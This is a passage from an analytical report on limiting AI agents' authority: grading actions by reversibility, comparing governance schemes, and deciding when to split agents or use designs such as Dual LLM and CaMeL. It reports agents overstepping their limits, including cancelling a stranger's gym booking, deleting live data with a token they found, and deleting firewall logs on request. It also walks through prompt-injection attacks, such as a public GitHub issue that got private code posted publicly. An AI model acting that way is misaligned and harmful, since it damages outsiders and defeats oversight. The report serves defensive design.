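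Suppose an agent rewrites 20,000 customer addresses in the wrong format. Anyone can correct one in two minutes, but correcting all of them by hand would take one person nearly 17 weeks of full-time work. Restoring the old values from a log would be much quicker, but it would overwrite any changes customers had made since. Later steps can also turn a reversible error into an irreversible one. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, and other steps in the supply chain then order too much or too little stock. The figure is easy to correct, but a supplier may already have shipped the goods. The grade should therefore apply to the largest batch the agent can change before anyone checks.

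### How published schemes grade actions

Three official or semi-official schemes from May and June 2026 deal with these questions, and they differ mainly in what they grade.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, comes closest to grading outcomes. An organisation that follows it writes an authorisation profile for each agent in each workflow, and classes every action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. It also keeps a register of "consequential events", which include dealings with customers and anything with significant legal, financial, security, safety, ethical or reputational effects. For each event, it records why the event is consequential, whether it is reversible, what check applies, who approves it and where to escalate a problem. It sets stricter limits on irreversible actions.

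The scheme's definition includes outsiders, since it covers effects "within the organization or externally". But it groups customers with strangers and does not cover whether they would notice a mistake. Reversibility is a single entry with no scale, so two teams could fill it in differently for the same action. The four parts of reversibility could be added to that entry without changing the rest of the scheme.

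IMDA's framework, launched in January 2026 and revised on 20 May, grades whole use cases. It treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact and lists five factors for each. Reversibility is one of the impact factors, and IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. None of the ten factors covers who bears the harm. The framework mentions patients and job applicants elsewhere, in examples of what can go wrong, but an organisation could complete the assessment without naming anyone outside its own business. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

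The framework also contains a more detailed scheme from Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore that replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Under the resulting scheme, the agent handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which includes changes to permissions and to live systems.

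This structure is sensible, but some actions may be in the wrong tier. Dayos describes everything in the lowest tier as fully reversible, so that staff can correct errors "without any lasting damage", but withdrawing access granted to the wrong person does not undo what that person has read. The agent asks the requester to confirm each proposal, but an impostor who wants someone else's password reset will confirm it. A reviewer audits a sample of these tickets only every two weeks, which leaves an attacker time to use a stolen account. Dayos reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates.

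The answer to Dayos's third question, whether a person can review each step, depends on the organisation and does not affect how much harm an error would do. If a dangerous action happens too fast for anyone to review, that is a reason to withhold it from the agent. A team under pressure could easily draw the opposite conclusion and let the agent proceed because review is impractical.

Australia's public-sector guidance addresses the system as a whole. On 4 June, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the Australian Government on its digital investments, announced its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. Government agencies that use AI agents should apply the addendum together with the standard. DTA (2026) says that different use cases need different levels of control, and that authorised staff should be able to watch a system in real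 time, adjust it, and pause or stop it. The announcement mentions "protecting both users and agencies" but contains no scale for single actions and no separate test for people who are neither users nor part of an agency.

DTA's *Agentic AI addendum* suggests the "human-on-the-loop" model as one form of oversight, in which a system runs by itself while people observe and intervene when needed. This works well for actions that stay reversible for longer than an observer takes to react. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, so this model would not have helped at the gym, where Andrew learned of the cancellation from the agent's own message after the place had gone.

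### Six actions graded

None of the three schemes can be copied unchanged, but their categories are compatible. The Forum's "conditional" category covers both a limit on size and a second person's approval. Separating these gives four grades: the agent can act alone, can act within a cap, can act only with a second participant, or does not have the power at all. The table applies these grades to an imaginary company whose agent handles office correspondence, customer records and refunds.

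| Action | Who is affected | Would they notice, and could they object? | Can anyone undo it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for the user to send | The user | Yes, before anything leaves | Yes, by deleting the draft | Act alone |
| Correct a customer's delivery address | One customer per change | Probably only when a parcel goes missing | Yes, from a log, until the parcel leaves | Act within a cap |
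| Refund a customer | The company | Yes, when it checks its accounts | Only if the customer cooperates | Act within a cap |
| Delete customer records that have a tested backup | Customers and the colleagues who serve them | Perhaps not until someone needs a record | Yes, until the backup expires, but without later changes | Require a second participant |
| Send a customer's file to an outside address | The customer and anyone named in the file | Probably not | No | Require a second participant |
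| Cancel a booking that belongs to a stranger | An outsider | Perhaps, but without learning why | Not reliably | Withhold |

The address change and the refund get the same grade for different reasons. An address is easy to restore, but the agent could change thousands, so the cap limits how many addresses it can change. A refund is hard to recover, but only the company loses money, so the cap limits the amount refunded.

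Sending out a customer's file can do far more harm than cancelling a stranger's booking, yet it gets the more permissive grade. This is because the company sometimes has good reason to send a file, for instance to a customer's solicitor, but its agent never needs to cancel a stranger's booking. Least privilege rules out any outcome the agent's job does not require, however small the harm, so the grades matter only for outcomes the job may require.

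### Why multiplying scores can hide the worst outcome

Many organisations already have a method for ranking risks, in which they score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Suppose the agent often puts the wrong date on an internal meeting, and very rarely sends a customer's file to the wrong person:

Wrong meeting date: likelihood 4 × impact 2 = 8

File sent to the wrong person: likelihood 1 × impact 5 = 5

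If the company requires approval for anything that scores 8 or more, its staff will approve meeting dates while the files go out unchecked. Adding reversibility as a third score, from 1 for easily undone to 5 for permanent, fixes this example because the meeting still scores 8 and the file now scores 25. But a batch of wrong addresses with scores of 4, 3 and 3 comes to 36 and ranks above the file. Multiplying the scores means that a low likelihood can offset the permanence of the harm.

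One problem is that the scores are only ranks. An impact of 5 is not five times as bad as an impact of 1, and might be ten thousand times as bad. Using sums of money solves that problem, but very different risks can still have the same expected cost. A one-in-ten chance of losing £50 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing £5 million both have an expected cost of £5. A company can budget for the £50 losses, but a single loss of £5 million might close it. If the harm falls on outsiders, the company's expected cost may not include it.

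An error that is rare per action can also become likely over a year, because agents act so quickly. An agent that takes 400 actions of a given kind on each of 250 working days takes 100,000 a year. If the error occurs once in 100,000 such actions, the company should expect about one a year, and the chance of at least one is roughly 63% if the errors are independent. The error rate is also usually a guess. An attacker who plants instructions in an email is trying to cause the error on purpose, so past frequencies are little help in predicting how often it will happen.

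A safer method is to check first for serious harm that nobody could reverse in time. Any action that could cause such harm requires at least a second participant, however unlikely the harm seems. Multiplying likelihood by impact is then a reasonable way to rank the remaining actions, whose possible losses are recoverable and of similar size.

Almost no action can be completely undone. Even a meeting scheduled for the wrong date wastes time that can't be recovered. If every such action needed approval, reviewers would stop reading the requests. Reviewing 300 emails a day from one agent would take five hours at one minute each. The World Economic Forum warns that frequent checks can turn into routine approvals and recommends directing reviewers to consequential events. The threshold for approval therefore has to require both serious harm and irreversibility, and the organisation has to define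 serious harm before it sees how many approvals that definition will create.

### What each grade allows

An agent that may act on its own still needs a log, and someone has to read it while the actions can be undone. If a deleted file stays recoverable for seven days, an audit every two weeks will find some deletions too late. The undo period should determine how often audits happen, though in practice people often set the audit schedule first.

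A cap limits how much the agent can do before someone else must be involved. It can apply to an amount, a number of records, a period or a list of permitted recipients. Per-action limits are easy to exceed in total by accident. An agent limited to £50 per refund can give away £4,900 in a hundred refunds of £49, so the cap also needs a daily total. The Forum suggests spending caps and rate limits to control what agents cost to run, but they also limit the damage agents can do. As with any permission, the system that makes the change has to enforce the cap.

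When an action requires a second participant, the agent can prepare it but cannot complete it alone. How to build in that requirement depends on where the organisation draws the boundaries between roles. Under the grading, the reviewer looks at who is affected and how the action could be undone if it is wrong. Andrew would have learned almost nothing from a request to "update the waiting list", but he would surely have refused a request to cancel the booking of the person in first place.

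Even if he had agreed, the cancellation would have been just as unfair to the other member. Andrew had no right to cancel the booking, so he could not give the agent that right. Keeping a person in the loop, as the directorate advises, does not solve this problem. A second participant is a good safeguard when the organisation has the right to act but might act wrongly. If neither the agent nor the approver has that right, the organisation should not give the agent the power to act.

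Withholding a power means closing every route the agent has to the outcome. Sometimes a designer can instead change the action so that it deserves a milder grade, as Railway did by delaying API deletions. A mail system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a company can send refunds in a batch at the end of the day. A delay often takes less work than an approval and doesn't depend on how carefully a reviewer reads each request, but it only helps if someone checks the action before the delay ends.

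Andrew could not have withheld the power to cancel other people's bookings, because he did not know he had it. According to IBTimes UK, the website displayed limits that the underlying system did not enforce. An inventory based on the website would have missed this outcome, so nobody would have graded it. Outcomes missing from the inventory need a default. An organisation can set the permissions on its own systems to refuse everything that nobody has specifically allowed. It doesn't control the permissions on someone else's service, so the safest default there is to let the agent read what is public and require it to ask a person before changing anything.

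## Deciding whether to divide the agent or limit it

An organisation that has listed and graded its agent's outcomes will usually find some that the agent should not control alone. It has six ways to deal with them, and only the last requires a second agent. In rough order of the effort needed to set them up, it can remove the power, replace the step with ordinary code, narrow the agent's permissions, grant them for one task at a time, require a person's approval, or divide the agent.

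### Six options, cheapest first

An online shop might use an agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders, correct addresses and pay refunds. The agent can make a mistake, follow instructions planted in an email, or use its permissions for someone who has no right to the result.

Removing a power often takes only an afternoon. If the agent can delete customer records but its job never requires it, the shop should remove that permission. If the agent has no other way to cause a deletion, none of the three kinds of failure can then lead to one, but the agent's remaining powers are unaffected. Somebody also has to make the occasional legitimate deletion. A team that forgets this will probably restore the permission the first time a customer asks the shop to erase their data.

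Ordinary code can take over any step that needs no judgement. Suppose the shop refunds every parcel that the courier has recorded as lost. A short program can look up the order, check the courier's record and refund the price to the card used. The program never reads the customer's email, so a sentence planted there can't affect it, and it won't make up an amount. Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents*, from its December 2025 adoption guidance, includes a decision tree for organisations planning an agent. An early branch leads to "Use code or nongenerative AI models", well before the tree reaches the choice between one agent and several.

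Code can fail too. A bug affects every order that triggers it, and a false entry in the courier's system leads to a refund that isn't owed. A conventional program can also be a confused deputy, as Tymshare's compiler was.

An agent and a program can also share a step. The agent could read the email and output only an order number and a reason from a fixed list, while the program works out the amount and destination from the order record. A deceived agent might then refund the wrong order, but it couldn't choose the sum or send the money to a new account. *Design agents for specific and atomic tasks*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends similar checks. Software rejects out-of-scope requests before the model sees them, and the model's output has to fit a fixed structure.

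Some refunds need judgement, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a damaged lamp. If the agent has to make these decisions, the shop can restrict it to refunds of up to £50, on orders from the last 90 days, to the card used for the purchase, and cap the daily total. These restrictions limit the loss, whatever its cause. The agent can still make mistakes within them, and a customer who discovers which phrases get a refund can keep using them until the refunds reach the daily cap.

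The shop can also grant permissions per task, so that the agent can change order 4417 only while it is handling a complaint about order 4417. An email about one order then can't lead to changes in anyone else's, though the agent can still mishandle that order. Something other than the agent has to determine which order the task concerns, because an attacker could trick the agent into naming a different one.

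Requiring a person's approval separates authority without a second agent. It stops mistakes and deceptions that are visible in the request, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account, but not a plausible refund based on a forged photograph. Approval is easy to introduce but takes a lot of staff time. Reviewing forty refunds a day at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, or about 333 hours over 250 working days, and a busy reviewer will start to skim. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it could misjudge the need for approval as well as the action itself.

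If the shop divides the agent, one agent reads the emails and another pays the refunds. Each has its own credentials, and neither can complete a refund alone. An email that deceives the reading agent produces only a request, which the paying agent can compare with the order record. The remaining danger is that the paying agent accepts whatever the reading agent passes on.

The protection depends on how independently the two agents fail. If an email deceived each of them one time in a hundred, and the failures were independent, it would deceive both one time in 10,000. But two copies of the same model reading the same email are unlikely to fail independently, so it could deceive both close to one time in a hundred. The agent that makes payments is much safer if it never sees the email.

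Most organisations will need to combine several of these options. Trying them in this order makes sense because each one leaves less for the next to handle. A shop that uses a program to refund lost parcels and caps other refunds at £50 may find the remaining risk too small to justify a second agent.

### The patching agent

In the six agencies' scenario, a patching agent installed a patch and also deleted the firewall logs because an insider from outside the IT group asked it to. Even if these unrelated tasks were divided between a patching agent and a log agent, the insider could send the same request to the log agent, which would have the permissions to comply. The patching agent might even forward the request. Nobody in the scenario needs an agent that can delete firewall logs. If old logs take up too much space, a fixed rule can delete them after a year.

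The remedy is a narrower permission. The agencies recommend isolating agents in "enclaves with no write access to logs" and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The isolation alone would have preserved the logs, however badly the agent misread the insider's request.

Writing that permission takes some care because installers often run with administrator rights, and a program with those rights can usually delete logs. An agent that can install any program can therefore install one that deletes the logs, even if its own credential doesn't give it access to the log files. It is better for the agent to send its requests to an update service that installs only signed packages from an approved list. The firewall can also send a copy of its log to a machine on which the agent has no account.

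The insider also had no legitimate reason to order a patch on every device. The narrower permission doesn't prevent such an order, which may be harmless but could restart computers in the middle of a working day. To prevent this, the organisation has to check who is making the request. The agencies recommend verifying a caller's identity against the groups the caller belongs to, and a request from outside the IT group would fail that check.

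Dividing the agent would make this check harder to get right. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* points out that agents serving many users need broad access to the organisation's knowledge but must not return anything a particular user isn't allowed to see. Every agent has to apply the user's limits, so each added agent is another place where a developer can forget to apply them.

### The test for division

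An organisation should divide an agent when one job needs a combination of powers that no single participant should have, and granting those powers at different times would not keep them separate.

These powers may each be acceptable alone. Changing a supplier's bank details and releasing a payment are both routine, but anyone who can do both can divert the company's money. The patching agent had no such pair of powers once it lost access to the logs. The coding agent at PocketOS didn't either, and its job didn't require the right to delete anything in the live system.

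The part of the test about timing matters because an agent can carry out a fraud without ever holding both permissions at once. Suppose a company lets its agent edit supplier records only on Mondays and release payments only on Fridays. On Monday the agent reads a forged letter and changes an account number, and on Friday it pays that account. The agent made both the change and the payment alone, so in the terms of Chen and colleagues' *AuthorityLens*, the smallest group that can bring about the payment still has one member.

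Clearing the agent's memory on Wednesday wouldn't help, because the false number is in the supplier record. Giving Friday's work to a second agent wouldn't help either if that agent pays whatever account is on file. The second participant has to make its own decision, based on something the first can't change, such as a call to the phone number in the original contract.

The attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, in which researchers used a public issue to get private code posted in public comments, illustrates the test. If answering public issues doesn't require private code, the organisation only has to remove that access. If some answers do require it, the job combines reading strangers' text, reading secrets and publishing, and no single agent should do all three. Granting access to the private code only for the minute the agent needs it doesn't help, because the stranger's text is already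 in the model's context by then.

Granting powers at different times works when nothing harmful carries over from one period to the next. At PocketOS, the agent guessed that a deletion would affect only the test environment. If it had had access to live credentials only during tasks on the live system, the wrong guess would have done no damage, and one agent could have kept working in both environments.

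A job can meet the test and still not need a second agent, because a person or a program may be able to hold one of the conflicting powers. A shop with three supplier changes a month can have a bookkeeper confirm them, but a shop with three hundred a day will probably want one agent to make the changes and another to confirm them.

### Microsoft's criteria and Amazon's

The two companies give different advice about where to start. Microsoft recommends starting with several agents when the work crosses a security or compliance boundary, when separate teams own parts of it, or when the organisation expects the system to grow beyond about three to five functions. Simple jobs can use a single agent without testing that choice first. In most other cases, Microsoft recommends testing a single agent first and warns, "Don't assume role separation requires multiple agents." One agent can often act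 as planner, reviewer and executor by switching between personas that each have their own prompts and tool permissions.

AWS's *Design specialized agents following actor model principles* starts from the opposite presumption, that "Multi-purpose agents concentrate risk." AWS wants each agent to perform one function and have its own access role, limited to the resources that function needs. It recommends splitting an agent if its job can't be described in a single sentence without using "and".

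AWS's reasons mostly concern reliability. A model's output varies from run to run, so AWS prefers to confine that variation to a small job that a team can test, monitor and replace separately. Microsoft gives more weight to the hand-offs between agents, each of which adds delay, another set of credentials and another place for errors.

Microsoft's advice on personas is sound for improving the quality of an agent's work but poor for limiting its authority. A new persona changes the text the model works from, but unless something else changes too, an agent that switches from executor to reviewer keeps the executor's credentials. Changing tool permissions with the persona is better, but the agent can still edit a supplier's record in one persona and pay that supplier in the next. Microsoft acknowledges that a single agent with a broad job needs permissions for everything it might do.

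The AWS sentence test is easy to apply, but its result depends more on how the agent's job is worded than on what the agent is allowed to do. "This agent handles procurement" passes because it contains no "and", yet the agent might choose the vendor, sign the contract and pay the bill, while "This agent translates and summarises press releases" fails even though the agent can't hurt anyone. The separate access role is the part of AWS's advice that reduces what an agent can do, so a team that splits the prompts but leaves every agent on one shared credential gets none of that benefit.

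The table applies both companies' criteria, and the test for division, to four jobs.

| Job | Microsoft | AWS | Test for division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate and summarise press releases | One agent | Two agents | One agent |
| Answer product questions from manuals that three teams own | Several agents | Probably several | One agent |
| Install approved patches | One agent | One agent | One agent |
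| Prepare and validate bank transfers | Several agents | Two agents | Two agents, or one agent and a person |

The companies agree about the bank transfers. Microsoft itself cites financial firms that have one agent prepare transactions and another validate them. The companies differ on cases like the press releases, where little or no authority is at stake, so an organisation can choose whichever arrangement works better.

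Staff at Microsoft have also argued much more strongly for using several agents. In *Designing Multi-Agent Intelligence*, Liu, Rotta and colleagues (2025) argue that giving one agent central access to financial, health and personal data violates least privilege, which is right if the agent has all that access at once. They also claim that a failure in one agent does not cascade across the system, which is much too optimistic. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, planning, retrieval and execution agents keep passing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which later agents accept as true. Separate agents contain a failure only if they don't trust each other's output, and most designs require at least some trust.

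### Performance and cost

Many organisations use several agents because they expect better results. Anthropic's influential *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes one such system, in which a lead agent sends out subagents to search for information in parallel. According to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a team of agents combining Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tasks.

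The team also used far more computing. Providers measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes (unrelated to access tokens). ZenML reports that the design used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work*, by daniel-guooo, reports that Anthropic put ordinary agents at about four times the tokens of a chat, so the team used nearly four times as many as one agent. In a separate analysis of web-research tasks, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% may come from the extra computing.

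*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with a team on questions that require several linked facts, giving both the same allowance of thinking tokens. The single agent matched or beat the team across two datasets, three model families and five team designs, except when it became bad enough at using the material it was given. That can happen with very long inputs, and it is a reason to divide the work even when security is not a concern.

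A larger experiment, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), found that the result depends heavily on the task. It compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 configurations. The prompts, tools and computing budget were the same throughout. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the other three, they debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

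| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but almost none of the individual results were close to that. Financial analysis divides naturally because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. In Minecraft, where the tasks don't divide at all, a single agent crafted a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe and moving six blocks into place. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe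 and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent had necessary work. The software results fit ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, which describes multi-agent teams as less effective on tightly interdependent tasks such as coding.

Teams also took longer. A single agent needed an average of 7.2 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Independent agents needed 11.4, debating agents 26.1, agents with a coordinator 27.7, and the combined design 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the averages, in which *T* is the number of turns and *n* the number of agents:

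*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The exponent is above 1, so the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. The curve gives about 13 turns for two agents, 24 for three and 69 for six. These figures are rough because the number of turns varied a great deal among teams of the same size, depending on how much they talked.

Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a helpful rule of thumb, but the office tasks are an exception, because the debating team improved on a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time. The statistical interaction behind the threshold also weakens when the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks, and the researchers then treat it as a pattern rather than a confirmed effect.

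They also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure, based on the agents' logs, estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, and is easy to misread as a rise in failed tasks. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53.4% with one agent to 63.0% with independent agents.

The most efficient team is not necessarily the cheapest. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in web development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use, which the organisation pays for, kept rising as the team grew.

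### Dividing for authority

Kim and colleagues gave every design the same tools. This was necessary for a fair comparison of performance, but it means that adding agents duplicated authority instead of dividing it. An organisation can't conclude from the financial results that three agents are safer than one, or from the Minecraft results that separating payment from approval is a bad idea.

A division made to separate authority can also be much smaller. It may need only two agents and one short, structured request between them, with no debate or coordinator. Its overhead should be nearer the low end of the range that Kim and colleagues measured, although their experiment didn't test such a design. An organisation should still expect the divided agent to complete fewer tasks. If a single agent completed 52 tasks in a hundred and the divided version completed 49, people would have to finish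 three more. That extra work is worth accepting when an action could do serious and irreversible harm, but not when the task is summarising press releases.

Poor performance can also undermine security. When a divided system keeps failing, someone under pressure to finish the work will be tempted to give one agent the other's permissions. A team should therefore test the divided system on real tasks before relying on it, and fix the hand-off if too many tasks get stuck there.

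The scores are out of date. The strongest models in the experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's 90.2% is a comparison with Claude Opus 4. Newer models perform better than all of these, so the single agent's 34.9% success rate on financial tasks is now too low to plan around. If the threshold is even roughly right, the gain from a team shrinks as the single agent improves, so the 80.8% figure is probably the most out of date. The contrast between tasks that divide and tasks that don't is likely to last longer. Kim and colleagues report that the designs ranked in a consistent order on frontier models they had not used to build their predictions.

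### Whether better models remove the need

One objection to dividing agents at all is that general-purpose agents keep improving. They make fewer mistakes, and a single agent can keep the whole job in context, while a team has to summarize it in messages. If one agent soon does everything better than five, dividing it will only add delay and new ways to fail.

The objection is largely right about dividing an agent to improve performance. Microsoft already advises testing a single agent before building several, and as models improve, a single agent will pass that test more often.

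The argument that more capable models make division unnecessary is much weaker when the division is meant to limit authority. A more capable model makes fewer errors of some kinds, but its ability doesn't limit what it can reach when it is mistaken or deceived. Suppose a new model makes a serious error once in 100,000 actions, where the old one made it once in 10,000. If the company responds by raising the agent's workload from 100,000 actions a year to two million, it should expect 20 serious errors a year instead of 10. Each error can do as much damage as before, or more if the company has also trusted the new agent with larger payments.

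A more capable agent can also have more authority with the same permissions, because it finds routes that a weaker one would miss. The agent at the Australian gym discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. At PocketOS, the agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Neither discovery was especially clever, and a better model will presumably find less obvious routes.

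Testing can't settle the matter either. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, so a good test record is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave with live payments. Companies have long required two signatures on large payments, even from highly competent finance directors. A competent director can still be deceived or dishonest, and the second signature limits the loss in either case.

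The objection has some force for small, recoverable losses. If a new model follows planted instructions so rarely that the expected loss from £50 refunds falls below the cost of running a second agent, the shop should go back to one agent with a cap. For a payment that could close the business, the shop would need to know that deceiving the model was practically impossible, which is very hard to establish when an attacker gets unlimited attempts.

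## Choosing the boundaries between roles

The usual boundaries between an agent's roles separate reading from writing, preparing an action from approving or executing it, handling untrusted text from holding private data or sending messages out, and one customer, department or system from another. Each boundary prevents a particular kind of harm and does little about the rest, so even a well-built boundary can fail to reduce the main danger if it is in the wrong place.

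### Reading and writing

Giving one role permission to read a system and another permission to change it limits the unwanted changes that a mistaken or deceived agent can cause. Suppose a museum's agent reads the catalogue and suggests corrections, and a short program enters them. If the agent wrongly concludes that 300 paintings are forgeries, but the program is limited to 20 such corrections a day, a curator will probably notice the mistake before the second batch is entered.

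GitHub, which hosts software projects, uses this boundary in Agentic Workflows, its service for giving routine project work to an AI agent. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can read a project but can only add its proposed changes to a queue. After the agent finishes, ordinary software checks the queue. It drops any kind of change that the workflow's author did not allow, limits the number of changes, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses. According to GitHub's documentation, even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify a project.

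The design does much less to prevent disclosure. In July 2026, the security company Noma published the attack in which an agent on this service revealed private code in public comments. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the agent in Noma's test could read issues, which anyone can file on a public repository, and the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. It could also post public comments without a person's approval. The agent posted a private repository's README, the file that introduces a project, without changing that repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) confirms that the workflow's own settings gave the agent the tool for posting comments.

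An organisation has to set up this combination itself. By default, GitHub lets an agent read the current repository and public ones. The agent can read other private repositories only if somebody configures extra authentication. In March, four months before Noma's disclosure, GitHub announced plans for controls that depend on whether a repository is public or private. Forkast reports that GitHub responded to the disclosure by updating its documentation and did not issue a security advisory.

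### Preparing, approving and executing

Separating the roles that propose, approve and carry out an action stops one participant from completing a harmful action alone. At a charity, for instance, an agent could draft a grant payment, a trustee could approve it, and a program could send the money. The division fails if the agent can edit the payment after the trustee has approved it, because the program could then send a payment the trustee never approved.

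*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from researchers at Amazon that runs agents and enforces what each may do. The system ties each approval to an exact version of a file. One participant writes the file, and another approves it by recording its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. A third participant can run only a file whose hash matches the recorded one, so any later edit cancels the approval.

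L3M uses a similar arrangement for building software, where text written by an agent becomes a program. A builder agent first downloads the project's outside packages, with network access but no access to the private source code. Then, without network access, it builds the program from the source code. A separate runner agent can execute the program but can't edit it or the source code, has no network access, and can write only to one empty folder. An instruction planted in the builder's material might produce a harmful program, but the builder can't run it, and an instruction that reaches the runner can't alter the program.

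The builder and runner roles partly overlap. Eisenach and colleagues point out that building software often involves running the project's own code, so the build stage needs its own confinement regardless of who may run the result.

The approver also has to see the part of the action that could do harm. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes dividing an agent into a planner, a verifier and an executor. The planner lists every step before any role reads outside material, the verifier checks the list, and the executor gets only the tool it needs for the current step. Text planted in the outside material then can't add a step, but it can corrupt the data that passes between steps.

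In one example, the plan is to find a company's latest report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can get a phishing message into the summary even if the executor follows the plan exactly. The verifier could not have caught this because it approved the plan before the summary existed. If a message's content could do serious harm, somebody has to approve it after it has been written.

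### Untrusted text, private data and outgoing messages

If the model that reads strangers' text has no private data and no way to send anything, an attacker who deceives it can do much less than in Noma's test. At a dental practice, one agent could read emails from the public and output only the requested appointment date, while another agent with access to patients' records checks the diary. If someone emails to ask for another patient's records, the request reaches only the agent that has no access to them.

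The best-known design of this kind comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It has a privileged model, which can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the design works as follows:

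1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores the text under a label such as "variable 1", and tells the privileged model only the label.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of variable 1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as variable 2.
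5. The privileged model asks the controller to display variable 2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can distort the quarantined model's summary, but it can't cause the assistant to delete anything, because the privileged model handles only the labels. Willison allows one exception, in which the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories and the controller checks that its answer is one of them.

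Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and it fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker might also persuade the user to copy and paste private data somewhere.

### CaMeL

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced a system called CaMeL, identified another weakness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which never sees the instruction, will then carry out the correct sequence of actions but send the document to the attacker.

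Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL deals with this. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to send Bob a reminder, the program might fetch the last email, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send the message to that address. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Because the email came from outside, the interpreter marks both the email and the extracted address as untrusted. Before sending anything, it checks the address against a security policy. If the address isn't on a trusted list, the interpreter can ask the user.

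Somebody has to write and maintain those policies, and the DeepMind researchers acknowledge that both this work and the requests for approval are a burden. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies for being "temporally local", so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole series of actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies further gaps, including that CaMeL assumes the user's first request is safe and that planted text could manipulate the output. A policy can't correct a false summary, though it can keep it from reaching a stranger.

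Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants instructions in the material they read. Accounts of CaMeL's performance on it differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance". *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%). *SecureClaw*'s own system completed 59. Because *SecureClaw* presents a competing system and had to adapt CaMeL to fit its test, 29.9% may understate what a well-configured version can do.

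Reruns reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) suggest that the policies cause much of the loss in task success. CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but its task success fell sharply. When it used the model MiMo-v2.5 with the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. Separating the two models is therefore not enough by itself, and an organisation that skips the policies because they reduce task success loses much of the protection.

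Two other attacks succeeded when the checks were off. Both were on a task where the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the agent wrote a program that could turn each instruction in the file into a tool call. Keeping untrusted text away from the privileged model gives little protection if the user has asked the agent to obey that text.

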